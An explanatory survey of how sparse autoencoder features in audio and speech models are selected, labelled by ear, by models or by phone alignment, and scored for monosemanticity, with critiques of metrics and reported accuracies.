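# Labelling and measuring the monosemanticity of sparse features in audio models

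## Sparse features in audio models and why they are hard to name

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct a larger network's internal activity from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is a feature, and the full set is a dictionary. Researchers first built such dictionaries for language models, in the hope that each feature would stand for one recognisable thing. They have since built them for audio models: Whisper, which transcribes speech; HuBERT, which learns from speech without transcripts; MusicGen, which composes music; and Qwen2-Audio, which answers questions about recordings. The features come out of training numbered but unnamed, so a person or another model has to find out what each one responds to, write a label and check it. Researchers separately ask how far a feature responds to that one thing only, which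 they call its monosemanticity.

### Frames, neurons and superposition

A computer represents sound as a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. *BabAR* (2026), a paper on children's speech, describes how HuBERT and related models process the waveform. Convolutional layers slide small filters along it, then transformer layers add context from the rest of the recording. The output is a series of vectors. In wav2vec 2.0, a close relative of HuBERT, every layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each 20 milliseconds of sound, according to *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025). Whisper starts from a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency band holds over time, but its encoder also produces 50 vectors a second. Each of these time steps is called a frame, so a ten-second clip has 500 frames.

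The transformer layers mix information across time, so the vector at a frame reflects more than its own 20 milliseconds. *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (Sadov, 2024) reports a feature in Whisper that activates in the gaps between words where a reader would expect a comma, a pattern nobody could identify from the gap alone.

A neuron is one coordinate of the model's own hidden layer. The obvious way to study a model is to take its neurons one by one and look for the sounds that drive each of them up. Sadov tried this on Whisper tiny, the smallest version. One neuron had its strongest positive values on the sound "m", which looks encouraging, except that its strongest negative values fell on "m" as well. The next neuron responded most to "j", less to "sh", "tr" and "ch", and went negative on "s" and now and then on "r" or "t". A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic.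 (Whether "j" and "ch" are unrelated is a fair question, and it comes back below.)

These neurons sit inside the feed-forward part of a transformer block, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives each coordinate some reason to carry its own meaning. The residual stream, the running sum that passes from block to block, gives no such reason, because one could rotate all its axes and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's behaviour. Most sparse autoencoders for audio work on the residual stream, so it would be unsurprising if single coordinates there seemed to mix several meanings.

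The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network has more things to represent than it has coordinates, so it gives each thing a direction instead of an axis, and the directions overlap. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) adopts this explanation for Whisper and HuBERT. Several authors disputed it in 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the mixed neurons of an early image model mostly to flaws in its architecture. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons in language models add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Neither result concerns audio models, and it is still unclear how much of the polysemanticity in Whisper's neurons comes from superposition.

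### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let x be the vector at one frame, with d numbers in it. The encoder turns x into a longer vector z with m numbers, one for each feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the offsets b and c to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many millions of frames. Each column of D is the direction of one feature in the model's activation space. The function σ keeps most of z at zero. In the older design, σ only replaces negative values with zero, and training adds a penalty on the total size of z. Most of the audio studies use the top-k rule, which keeps the k largest of the m values and sets the rest to zero. Aparin and colleagues apply the rule to a batch, keeping the 50n largest values across n frames, so a single frame may have more or fewer than 50 active features.

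As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has two neurons and the dictionary has four features, with k = 1 and both offsets at zero. The feature directions are (1, 0) for the sound "m", (0, 1) for a hiss, (0.6, 0.8) for a dog's bark and (−1, 0) for a click, and the encoder uses the same four directions. For a frame with x = (3, 4.2), multiplying x by each direction gives 3, 4.2, 5.16 and −3. The top-k rule keeps only the 5.16, so z = (0, 0, 5.16, 0), and the decoder returns 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.096, 4.128), with a squared error of 0.0144. The first neuron has a value of 3 here and would have the same value for a frame with a clear "m", but the third feature distinguishes the two frames. In Whisper-small, the same step uses 768 coordinates and 6,144 features, keeping about 50 per frame.

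This objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features and has no term for meaning, so a feature can be useful without matching anything a person has a word for. The comma feature is identified only as number 7744 in its dictionary until someone examines it.

### How features of language models get their names

The standard naming procedure derives from work that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, originally for neurons. Researchers run a large body of text through the model and store the passages on which a feature is most active. A second language model, the explainer, receives these passages with the activating words marked and proposes a short label. In the original version, another model then receives the label and some fresh text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. The label's score is the agreement between predicted and real activity.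 An alternative called detection takes less compute. A judge receives a shuffled set of passages, some of which activate the feature, and has to pick those out using only the label.

All of this depends on the evidence and the label both being text, and on the labeller being a model made for text.

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran one such pipeline on both text and speech. Their text-to-speech model, CosyVoice3, processes text and speech tokens in a single sequence, so some features are active mostly on text, some mostly on speech and some on both. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a label for each feature from its five strongest examples. It then rated how well other examples fit the label, from 0 to 10, using a mix of weaker examples of the same feature and examples of other features. The score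 is the probability that an example of the labelled feature gets a higher rating than an example of another feature, so guessing would score 0.5. For 668 features of each kind at one late layer, text features scored 0.921, speech features 0.653 and mixed features 0.558.

This large gap probably doesn't measure hearing alone. At the same layer, the dictionary reconstructed speech positions less well than text positions (it explained 0.08 less of the variance), so some speech features may have been messier to begin with. Koriagin and colleagues also point out that one Gemini model both wrote and judged the labels, which could inflate the scores.

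### What is missing in audio

A single audio frame is too short to tell a listener much, whereas a word of text can be read by itself and its neighbours seen at a glance. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) calls 20 milliseconds of music "almost imperceptible", and even a handful of such snippets tells a listener little. The labeller therefore needs a longer stretch of sound, most of which lies outside the frame. In the CosyVoice3 study, the labeller heard one second of audio around a 40-millisecond speech token, so 96% of what it heard lay outside the token that activated the feature.

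Sounds also overlap. A single frame of a street recording can hold a voice, an engine and rain, whereas text arrives one token at a time. A feature that is active whenever it rains may be responding to the rain or to tyres on the wet road. Even a voice on its own combines a phone (a single speech sound), a pitch, an accent and a mood. *AR&D* (Faisal, Huy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I'm fine", which can express well-being or anger depending on the tone. A transcript doesn't show which of a voice's properties a feature responds to.

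Audio features are also hard to name because the models available to label them are limited. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), who introduced *AND*, the first framework for naming the neurons of audio models, explain why they could not simply borrow tools from computer vision. Some of those tools rely on segmentation models, which mark every pixel of an image with the object it belongs to. Others rely on CLIP, a model that matches images with texts. The nearest audio equivalent of a segmentation model is a sound-event detector, which marks when each sound starts and ends, but these detectors know few classes because their training sets are small. Scarce data also limits models that match audio with text. According to *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), audio-understanding models still could not describe features as robustly as language models do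 for text. The score of 0.653 in 2026, from a much newer model, suggests that the problem has eased but not disappeared.

People can label audio features by listening to clips, but this is slow. Singh and colleagues calculate the listening time for one dictionary of 65,536 features. If only 1% of the features are active and a listener plays ten ten-second clips for each active feature, the listening takes 18.2 hours, not counting time to think. Their study has dictionaries for several layers and settings.

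### One thing, relative to a vocabulary

Faisal and colleagues define a monosemantic feature as one that consistently captures a single characteristic, such as rising pitch. This definition is hard to apply because what counts as a single characteristic depends on how sounds are classified. One feature that Sadov lists responds to "ch" and "sh", which are two phones but share a place of articulation, since the tongue makes both in the same part of the mouth. Another responds to sirens, animal cries and crying infants. This feature is polysemantic if sounds are classified by source, but it might be following one acoustic property, a loud wail with a sliding pitch.

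A feature is monosemantic relative to a stated list of things if it responds to one item on the list and to no other. Audio studies use three main kinds of list. Phones, of which English has roughly forty, suit speech and change many times a second. Labels for sound sources, such as dog, siren and guitar, come from tagged collections such as ESC-50, which has 50 classes, and usually apply to a whole clip. Acoustic properties such as pitch, loudness and noisiness are quantities, so someone must choose how high a pitch has to be to count as high.

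A judgement that a feature is monosemantic against one list of labels doesn't carry over to another list, and it can overstate how monosemantic the feature is. For example, a feature that is active on both "s" and the hiss of a gas leak looks monosemantic when it is tested only on speech recordings against a list of phones, because neither the recordings nor the list includes gas leaks.

### The main studies

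Most of the evidence on how well such labels work comes from seven studies. Wu and colleagues named neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder, so their work is the natural point of comparison. In the newest study, *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) labelled features of Qwen3-TTS, a model that speaks any text in a voice copied from a short recording. In the table, k is the number of features that may be active at one time step.

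| Study | Model | Layers | Dictionary size and k | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | AST and BEATs, which classify sounds | Linear layers, including the output layer | None (neurons) | ESC-50 |
| Sadov, 2024 | Whisper tiny and large-v3 | Block 2 of tiny, among others | 200 features in the first dictionary; larger ones later, some with top-k | AudioSet to train the non-speech dictionary, ESC-50 to search it |
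| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | MusicGen Small and Large | Five in each | 4 or 32 times the layer's width (4,096 to 65,536); k = 32 or 100 | About 160,000 music clips, mostly of ten seconds |
| Aparin and colleagues, 2026 | Whisper-small and HuBERT-base | All 12 encoder layers of each | 6,144; k = 50 on average | Just under 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds |
| Faisal and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct | 5, 16 and 26 | 4, 8 or 16 times the layer's width; k = 250 | 108,317 clips from WavCaps and 10,039 from IEMOCAP |
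| Koriagin and colleagues, 2026 | CosyVoice3 | Several; most detail at layer 20 | 16,384; k = 50 on average | About 250 million tokens from Emilia, a speech corpus |
| Diwan and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-TTS (0.6B) | 3, 9, 14, 19 and 26 | 1,024 to 12,288, growing with depth; k = 96 | 85% of a 3,300-hour speech corpus |

The time step is 20 milliseconds in Whisper, HuBERT and MusicGen, 40 in CosyVoice3 and about 80 in Qwen3-TTS. Aparin and colleagues weighted their sources so that an average training batch was 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds, a much broader mix than HuBERT was trained on. They put HuBERT's training data at 60,000 hours, but the version they used, HuBERT-base, was trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks. Faisal and colleagues report most results for layer 26 with a dictionary eight times the layer's width, and they chose example clips from the same two collections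 they had used to train the dictionary.

The dictionaries also differ greatly in sparsity. At the earliest layer of Qwen3-TTS, 96 of 1,024 features (9.4%) may be active at each step. The figure is 0.8% in Whisper-small and 0.05% in the sparsest MusicGen dictionary. Greater sparsity tends to favour narrower features, so counts of clean features from different rows of the table are hard to compare.

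## Choosing the recordings that represent a feature

A labeller can listen to only a few recordings per feature, so researchers choose which ones. They run a collection of recordings, called a probing set, through the audio model and note how active each feature is at every frame. Then they rank either single frames or whole clips by some measure of activity and give the labeller the top few.

### Ranking single frames

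The most direct rule is to take the frames with the highest activation in the whole probing set. For CosyVoice3, Koriagin and colleagues found the 20 strongest tokens of each feature and cut a one-second clip around each token that fell in the speech part of the sequence. A sound needs to last only one token, or 40 milliseconds, to rank high under this rule. Several of the resulting labels name very short sounds, such as "k", "ing" and the sequence "if" or "ef", while others name longer events such as laughter and screaming.

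Neighbouring frames are very similar. A two-second laugh spans 50 tokens, so a single recording could fill all 20 places unless the search allows only one token per recording.

Aparin and colleagues start from the clips with the strongest activation, keep only the frames where the feature exceeds 0.1, and join these frames into two-second chunks of 100 frames. The labeller then hears almost only active frames. But for a phone that lasts 100 milliseconds, each chunk splices together about 20 separate occurrences, so it doesn't sound like natural speech. For Sadov's comma feature, which is active in the gaps between words, the chunk would be two seconds of near-silence.

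### Ranking whole clips

Ranking clips avoids the splicing, but it requires one number per feature for the whole clip. For a clip of T frames, with activation z_t at frame t, there are four obvious candidates:

- peak activation: the largest z_t
- mean activation: μ = (z_1 + … + z_T) / T
- active share: c = (number of frames with z_t > 0) / T
- the product of the last two: r = μ × c

Faisal and colleagues introduced the product in AR&D and called it the representativeness score. For example, clips A and B might each have ten frames. In clip A, the feature has an activation of 8 on one frame and zero on the others. In clip B, it has an activation of 1 on eight frames.

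| Measure | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak activation | 8 | 1 |
| Mean activation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Active share | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The peak puts A first, the mean cannot separate the two, and the product puts B far ahead.

Earlier work on images used the mean. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, averaged each feature's activation over the 576 patches of an image and took the five images with the highest averages. Singh and colleagues use the mean for music too, taking the ten highest clips. Faisal and colleagues object to carrying the method over to audio, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, whereas a single audio token may be too short to hold a meaningful sound. A high mean can come from one brief burst, and a high active share from a faint response that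 lasts throughout the clip. Faisal and colleagues therefore multiply the mean by the active share, so that a clip ranks high only if the response is both strong and sustained.

Duration affects the score much more than strength does. Let m be the average activation over the active frames only. The mean over the whole clip is then m × c, so the score is m × c². Doubling the strength doubles the score, but doubling the duration at the same strength quadruples it. To match clip B's score, the single active frame in clip A would need an activation of 64.

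The product rule works against brief sounds. A 100-millisecond phone fills five frames of a ten-second clip, or 1%, so c² is 0.0001. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 during that phone and an activation of 1 throughout any background hum. A clip with one such phone has ten times the peak of a clip with ten seconds of hum (10 against 1), but a tenth of the mean (0.1 against 1) and a thousandth of the product (0.001 against 1). A labeller who hears the top clips under the product rule would therefore name the feature after the hum.

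Clip length also affects the score, because Faisal and colleagues allow clips of different lengths. A one-second laugh fills half of a two-second clip and a tenth of a ten-second clip, so it scores 25 times higher in the shorter clip. Cutting the probing set into pieces of equal length would remove this effect, but short sounds would still be at a disadvantage.

### AR&D's test on FSD50K

Faisal and colleagues compared the rules by checking the feature names each one produced against FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds labelled by people. For each rule, they took the top four clips per feature and kept the 5,000 features with the highest monosemanticity scores. A captioning model and a language model then turned the clips into names. The baselines were random clips and Qwen2-Audio's activations without a sparse autoencoder.

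Names were matched to reference concepts using CLAP, a model that places recordings and texts in one vector space. The Hungarian algorithm pairs names and concepts one to one to maximize their total CLAP similarity. A pair counts as correct only if its similarity is above 0.7. Precision is the share of names with a correct partner. Recall here is the share of reference concepts with a correct partner, not a share of frames. F1 combines the two as 2PR / (P + R).

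| Basis of the names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Random clips | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Mean activation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Active share | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Product | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

These results are for layer 26. The product rule's lowest F1 was 0.49, at layer 5, which is higher than either simpler rule scored at layer 26. So for this kind of label, the product rule seems to improve on both simpler rules, and either of those is far better than picking clips at random.

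It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better clips. The monosemanticity score depends on the chosen clips, so each rule kept a different set of 5,000 features, and part of the gain may come from differences between these sets. CLAP also provides both the similarities for the monosemanticity score and the later evaluation of the names.

Faisal and colleagues don't report how many names and references they matched. Each correct pair uses one name and one reference, so recall divided by precision gives the number of names per reference, which is about 1.2 for the product, 1.0 for the mean and 4 for raw activations. Raw activations therefore have very low precision partly because there are more names to match, so recall is safer to compare. FSD50K has 200 sound classes, and matching 5,000 names one to one with 200 classes could not give a precision above 0.04. Faisal and colleagues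 must therefore have merged many of the names or used a larger set of references.

FSD50K also suits the product rule because its labels apply to whole clips and name sounds like rain or a guitar, which often last for much of the recording. A test on phones, which are much shorter, might well reverse the order.

### Which features are worth the listening

Some features are active too rarely for any rule to find enough clips, and others are active almost everywhere. Before labelling, Singh and colleagues remove features that are active in under 1% or over 25% of tracks, counting a feature as active in a track if its activation is above zero at any time step. They reason that a feature active in over 25% of tracks is probably diffuse or polysemantic. They describe the cut-offs as heuristic.

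Across both sizes of MusicGen, 4,697 features survived, roughly 0.4% of the about 1.1 million features in the 40 dictionaries. Half of them (2,344) came from a single dictionary, the wide one with k = 100 at layer 2 of MusicGen Large, while all the MusicGen Small dictionaries together supplied only 170. More survivors did not mean better labels, since in MusicGen Large the labels matched the clips better at later layers, where far fewer features survived.

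The 25% limit on the share of clips would exclude useful speech features. Ten seconds of English contain about a hundred phones drawn from a set of about forty, so a feature that responded only to "s" would be active in nearly every clip, and the filter would discard it. Counting frames instead of clips can give a very different result. Aparin and colleagues found that in Whisper and HuBERT, some features are active at least once in every clip, while most features are active on fewer than 10% of frames. A limit on the share of frames would suit brief sounds better. This applies to music too, because a feature that responded only to snare drums could easily be active in more than a quarter of pop tracks.

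Labelling by ear also takes longer when more features survive. Singh and colleagues estimated 18.2 hours for 655 features. At that rate, the 2,344 features from layer 2 would take 65 hours, and all 4,697 would take 130.

Features related to pitch can be labelled with less listening. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, trained three dictionaries on the same music at three pitches a semitone apart, and made all three use the same feature numbers at each frame. If feature 12 responds to C major chords in one dictionary, feature 12 in the next tends to respond to C sharp major. Lin and Xia then find the feature in the first dictionary whose direction is closest to that of feature 12 in the second, and add it to the series. Repeating this step can produce a ring of twelve features, one for each major chord. Once a listener has identified one or a few of them, the rest can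 be named from their order in the ring. With ten ten-second clips per feature, identifying one feature takes under two minutes of listening, compared with 20 minutes for all twelve.

Two music models, MuQ and MusicFM, have such rings for major and minor chords. Training encourages the dictionaries to line up but doesn't guarantee it, so a sensible labeller would check a second member of the ring before naming the rest. The method doesn't help with rain or laughter, which have no such series.

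### Labels from the strongest examples

All of these rules give the labeller recordings from the extreme end of a feature's activity. The best-known warning about this is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. For one neuron, the top Quora questions all asked about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences were about dated historical events, and the top sentences from novels showed people taking things out of bags and pockets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

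Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the ten sentences that most strongly activated each BERT neuron and, as a control, the top ten for random directions in BERT's activation space. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. The researchers explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction within one dataset contains a cluster of similar ones. A clear theme among the top ten is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents that theme, and the researchers advise testing on several datasets.

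Sparse features may suffer less from this than neurons, because they are inactive on most inputs, but the top examples are still a tiny part of their activity. In CosyVoice3, an average feature is active on about 3,000 of every million tokens, and the search keeps only 20. Singh and colleagues use ten clips because the single strongest one may be untypical. However, a feature that passes their filter is active in 100 to 2,500 tracks out of 10,000, so ten clips amount to between 0.4% and 10% of the tracks where it is active. Including clips with mid-range activations would help.

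Adding random examples doesn't fully solve the problem when scoring a label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examined a score that correlates labels with activations over the strongest examples and some random ones. The score failed a check for overly broad labels, while F1 passed.

### Activation thresholds

A feature's active share depends on the threshold above which a frame counts as active. Faisal et al. and Singh et al. use zero, while Aparin et al. use 0.1, which they chose by trial. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0.05 on 400 of a clip's 500 frames, 2 on another 50, and zero on the rest. Its active share is 90% with a threshold of zero but 10% with a threshold of 0.1, and the product falls to about a ninth. A threshold of 0.1 is also stricter in some dictionaries than in others, because the scale of the activations depends on how the researchers normalised the model's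 vectors before training.

For Whisper and HuBERT, the batch version of the top-k rule can keep a weak activation in one clip and set it to zero in another where more features respond strongly, even if the feature's own response is the same in both.

### Probing sets dominated by speech

A feature can only get a name for something that occurs in the probing set, and common sounds are more likely than rare ones to determine that name. Aparin and colleagues found that the labels for both of their models were mostly about speech, and they point out that the test recordings were mostly speech too. A feature that responds strongly to an alarm may also respond slightly to voices. If the set has hundreds of voices and only a few alarms, the many weak activations can push the label towards speech.

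Another of their analyses suggests that this did happen. They compared how often each feature was active in speech, music and other sounds, and counted it as specialised if it was active much more often in one domain than in the others. Measured by clips, 20 to 28% of Whisper's features specialised in music, while the share specialising in speech peaked at about 13% in the middle layers and fell to a few percent by layer 7. These figures are hard to reconcile with labels that are mostly about speech unless the probing set is partly responsible.

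Wu and colleagues try to correct for traits shared across a probing set. They separately summarise the clips with the highest activation and those with the lowest, then delete any point in the first summary that closely resembles one in the second. If every recording is free of noise, for example, both summaries will mention clear sound, so they delete that point. But in a set made up almost entirely of speech, the clips with the lowest activation also contain speech, so the method could delete "speech" from the label of a feature that responds to it.

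The lowest-activating clips are less informative for a sparse feature than for a neuron. A neuron has a different value for every clip, often a negative one, so its lowest clips are a definite group. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most clips, so thousands tie for the lowest value, and the four "least representative" clips in AR&D are in effect an arbitrary choice among them. A labeller would learn more from clips that sound similar to the top ones but don't activate the feature.

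### Surrounding sound

Even a well-chosen clip contains sounds unrelated to the feature. If the barks in a probing set mostly come from street recordings, the top clips for a bark feature will share traffic noise as well as barking.

Zhang and colleagues address the equivalent problem in images by blacking out the patches where the feature is inactive, so that the labelling model sees only the relevant part. AR&D sends whole clips for captioning. Koriagin and colleagues narrow the audio somewhat by using one-second clips and noting in the prompt that the relevant moment is near the middle. Silencing the inactive frames would be closest to blacking out patches, but it removes only what comes before and after the sound. If a car passes during a bark, the two sounds add together in the same frames, so no cut in time can separate them, whereas an object in a photograph usually hides what is behind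 it. It is better to find clips with barking and no traffic, which again depends on what the probing set contains.

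## Labelling speech features with phone alignments

If the probing set has transcripts, software can estimate when each phone starts and ends. Counting the phones that occur while a speech feature is active then shows which phone it responds to, without anyone having to listen to the audio. The count can cover every frame on which the feature is active, so the label doesn't depend on a handful of extreme examples. However, the labels come from a fixed list, so a feature that responds to something not on the list gets either no label or a wrong one.

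### From a transcript to a phone for every frame

A pronunciation dictionary first turns each word of the transcript into phones, so "map" becomes "m", "a", "p". For English, this is often the Carnegie Mellon dictionary, which uses 39 phones. The dictionary may lack names and rare words. The usual remedy, described in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), is to train a small model on the dictionary's entries, use it to predict the missing pronunciations, and check the predictions by hand.

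The phones and their order are now known, and forced alignment estimates when each one occurs. The most widely used tool is the Montreal Forced Aligner, according to its developers, McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*. The aligner summarises the spectrum of each 10 milliseconds of sound in 39 numbers. Each phone has a statistical model with three successive stages, and each stage assigns a probability to any set of 39 numbers. The aligner joins the models for all the phones in the sentence and looks for the division of the recording among them that makes the observed sound most probable.

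Training the aligner requires no hand-timed examples. The first pass divides each recording equally among its phones. Phone models estimated from this division then produce a better one, and the cycle repeats 40 times. A later stage trains separate models for the same phone depending on the neighbouring phones. Wagner and Zusag (2026) train their own aligner the same way in *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech*.

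The labeller then has to convert the aligner's times to frame numbers. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of what speech models retain of an earlier language, labels each frame with the phone that fills most of it. *Phoneme- and Word-Level Metrics Using Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Forced Alignment Evaluation* (Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger, 2026) instead uses the phone at the frame's timestamp. If an "m" lasts from 128 to 215 milliseconds, the first rule gives it five 20-millisecond frames, starting at 120, 140, 160, 180 and 200. The second rule gives it the same five if the timestamp marks the middle of a frame, but only the last four if it marks the start. Whisper pads every clip to 30 seconds, so the labeller also has to discard the frames after the recording ends.

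For each feature, the labeller then counts how many active frames belong to each phone and takes the phone with the highest count as the candidate label.

### Alignment errors and hand-made transcripts

McAuliffe and colleagues report mean boundary errors below 15 milliseconds on four benchmarks in English, Japanese and Korean. This average is less than one frame, but it still matters because phones are short. Suppose a feature is active for exactly the true extent of every "m", and each "m" lasts 80 milliseconds. If the aligner's boundaries are off by 15 milliseconds on average, early as often as late, about 15/80 of the feature's activity falls on frames labelled as a neighbouring phone. A perfect feature would therefore appear correct on only about 81% of its active frames. Counting only the middle frames of each phone avoids most of this loss, but it also misses features that respond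 to the beginnings or ends of phones.

Alignment errors are larger in conversation than in read speech. Wagner and Zusag compared the Montreal aligner's word boundaries with hand-placed ones and found a mean error of 18.6 milliseconds on read sentences and 25.3 on conversations. The conversation figure came from a wider search than the default, which discards candidate alignments too early and gave an error of 48.0 milliseconds. Even with the wider search, the error for words next to a laugh was 174 milliseconds, or almost nine frames. Labelling a laughter or hesitation feature this way is therefore likely to attribute some of its activity to nearby phones.

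In other languages the aligner may fail altogether. Akavarapu and colleagues trained it separately on 82 languages and found that the alignments fell into two groups, good and failed. To check alignments without hand-timed recordings, they sort a speech model's frames into 50 clusters and measure how much information the cluster gives about the phone. The check is a useful warning sign, but choosing the alignments that best agree with HuBERT and then using them to show that HuBERT's features agree with phones risks circularity. The Montreal aligner works from the spectrum alone, so it doesn't have this problem.

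A dictionary also records how people are supposed to pronounce a word, but many speakers say "test" without its final "t". If the dictionary lists only the full form, the aligner has to put a "t" somewhere. It models each phone as three stages of at least 10 milliseconds each, so the missing "t" takes up at least 30 milliseconds of some other sound. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* adds the shortened forms to the dictionary so that the aligner can select either form.

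Hand-made phone transcripts avoid both problems, because a phonetician writes down the sounds the speaker actually made and marks their boundaries. The best-known English examples are TIMIT, a collection of read sentences, and Buckeye, a collection of conversations. TIMIT also labels the silent closure of a "p" separately from the burst, so researchers can tell which half of the phone a feature responds to. However, such collections are small. TIMIT's training set has only about four hours of speech, so it contains few examples of a rare phone and even fewer of that phone in a particular word.

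### Activity from neighbouring phones and words

Even with exact phone times, a feature may not be active during the sound it represents. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested what a single frame of HuBERT, WavLM or wav2vec 2.0 contains. They used vector arithmetic. Because "b" differs from "d" in the same way as "p" differs from "t", the vector for "b" minus the one for "d" plus the one for "t" should be close to the one for "p". This works for the phone at the middle of the frame. In later layers it also works, less reliably, for the phones just before and after it, but the effect almost disappears two phones away.

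The directions for the three positions are roughly perpendicular, so the model can represent "this phone is voiced" separately from "the previous phone was voiced". A sparse autoencoder could plausibly learn a separate feature for each position.

A feature that means "the next phone is nasal" appears to respond to an odd assortment of vowels if the labeller tallies its activations against the current phone, although a tally against the next phone would contain mostly nasals. The labeller can therefore keep three tallies per feature, for the previous, current and next phone, and see which is most concentrated. Shifting all labels by a fixed number of frames is cruder, because Choi and colleagues find that the information changes at phone boundaries, not after a constant delay.

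Features that respond to whole words can also be mistaken for phone features. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, removed from HuBERT's vectors everything that the local phones could predict, and found that the later layers still distinguished words. The "th" sound in "the" occurs mostly in a few very common words, so a feature that responds to the word "the" would look like a good "th" feature on almost any count of phones. Counting words as well as phones would reveal the mistake.

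### Purity, recall, F1 and lift

Let A be the number of frames on which a feature is active, P the number of frames with a given phone, B the number with both, and N the number of frames in the probing set. Then:

- purity = B / A
- recall = B / P
- lift = purity / (P / N)

Purity is the share of the feature's active frames that carry the label, and recall is the share of the label's frames on which the feature is active. F1 is calculated as in the AR&D test, with purity in place of precision, so it is high only when purity and recall are both high. Lift compares purity with the base rate, the purity a feature active at random would have.

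Suppose a feature is active on 400 frames, of which 240 are "m", 100 are "n" and 60 are something else. The probing set has 800 "m" frames, which are 3% of all its frames. For the label "m", purity is 240/400, or 0.60, recall is 240/800, or 0.30, and lift is 0.60/0.03, or 20. If the label is "nasal" instead, purity rises to 340/400, or 0.85. Recall and lift then depend on how common nasals are, and the table assumes that they make up 10% of frames.

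| Measure | Label "m" | Label "nasal" |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lift | 20 | 8.5 |

Widening a label can never lower purity. The label "speech" would give this feature a purity close to 1 but would be useless. Its lift would be barely above 1 in a probing set of continuous speech, a sign that the label is uninformative. But lift can be misleadingly high for rare sounds. The middle sound of "measure" is very rare in English. If it filled 0.05% of frames, a feature with a purity of only 0.10 would have a lift of 200, despite responding to something else nine times out of ten.

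Low recall is a less serious fault. A large dictionary may split "m" among several features, each of which responds only to "m" but misses many instances of it. Low recall matters if someone wants to use one feature to detect "m", or to claim that the model represents "m" in a single place.

The frame counts also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because neighbouring frames of one "m" are nearly the same observation. At four frames per instance, 240 frames amount to about 60 spoken instances, perhaps from a few speakers. A confidence interval should treat the instance, or preferably the speaker, as the unit.

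### AudioSAE's phone accuracy

Aparin and colleagues applied this procedure to the last layer (layer 12) of Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using the Montreal aligner on 1,000 audiobook clips from LibriTTS. They labelled a feature with a phone if that phone accounted for more than half of the feature's active frames (a purity threshold of 0.5), with no condition on recall or lift. To test the labels, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active feature was labelled with that frame's phone. Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

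These numbers are high, but the test is lenient. About 50 features are active on an average frame, and the test doesn't penalize wrong labels. A frame of "m" counts as correct if one active feature is labelled "m" and nine are labelled as other phones.

Suppose that 50 labelled features were active on every frame and that each matched the right phone by chance 5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least one matched would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 0.92. It would be 0.72 if each feature had a 2.5% chance of matching, and 0.64 with 20 labelled features at 5%. These figures are only illustrative, since many features probably have no label and features are not independent. The real chance level could be anywhere in a wide range, and the published figures mean little without it.

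Aparin and colleagues report no chance baseline. They mention a threshold for deciding which features are active, but don't give its value for this test or say how many of the 6,144 features received a label. It is also unclear whether the 1,000 test clips are the same ones used to assign the labels.

Each labelled feature's label is correct on more than half of the frames where the feature is active, at least on the clips used for labelling. If four such features are active on a frame and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one label is correct is about 0.94. Real errors are surely correlated, since features that confuse "m" with "n" will tend to do so on the same frames, so reaching that probability would take more than four features. An accuracy of 0.92 is nevertheless compatible with a dictionary in which most labelled features barely pass the threshold. Although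 this accuracy is good evidence that the labelled features jointly carry information about phones, it is only weak evidence that any one of them is monosemantic.

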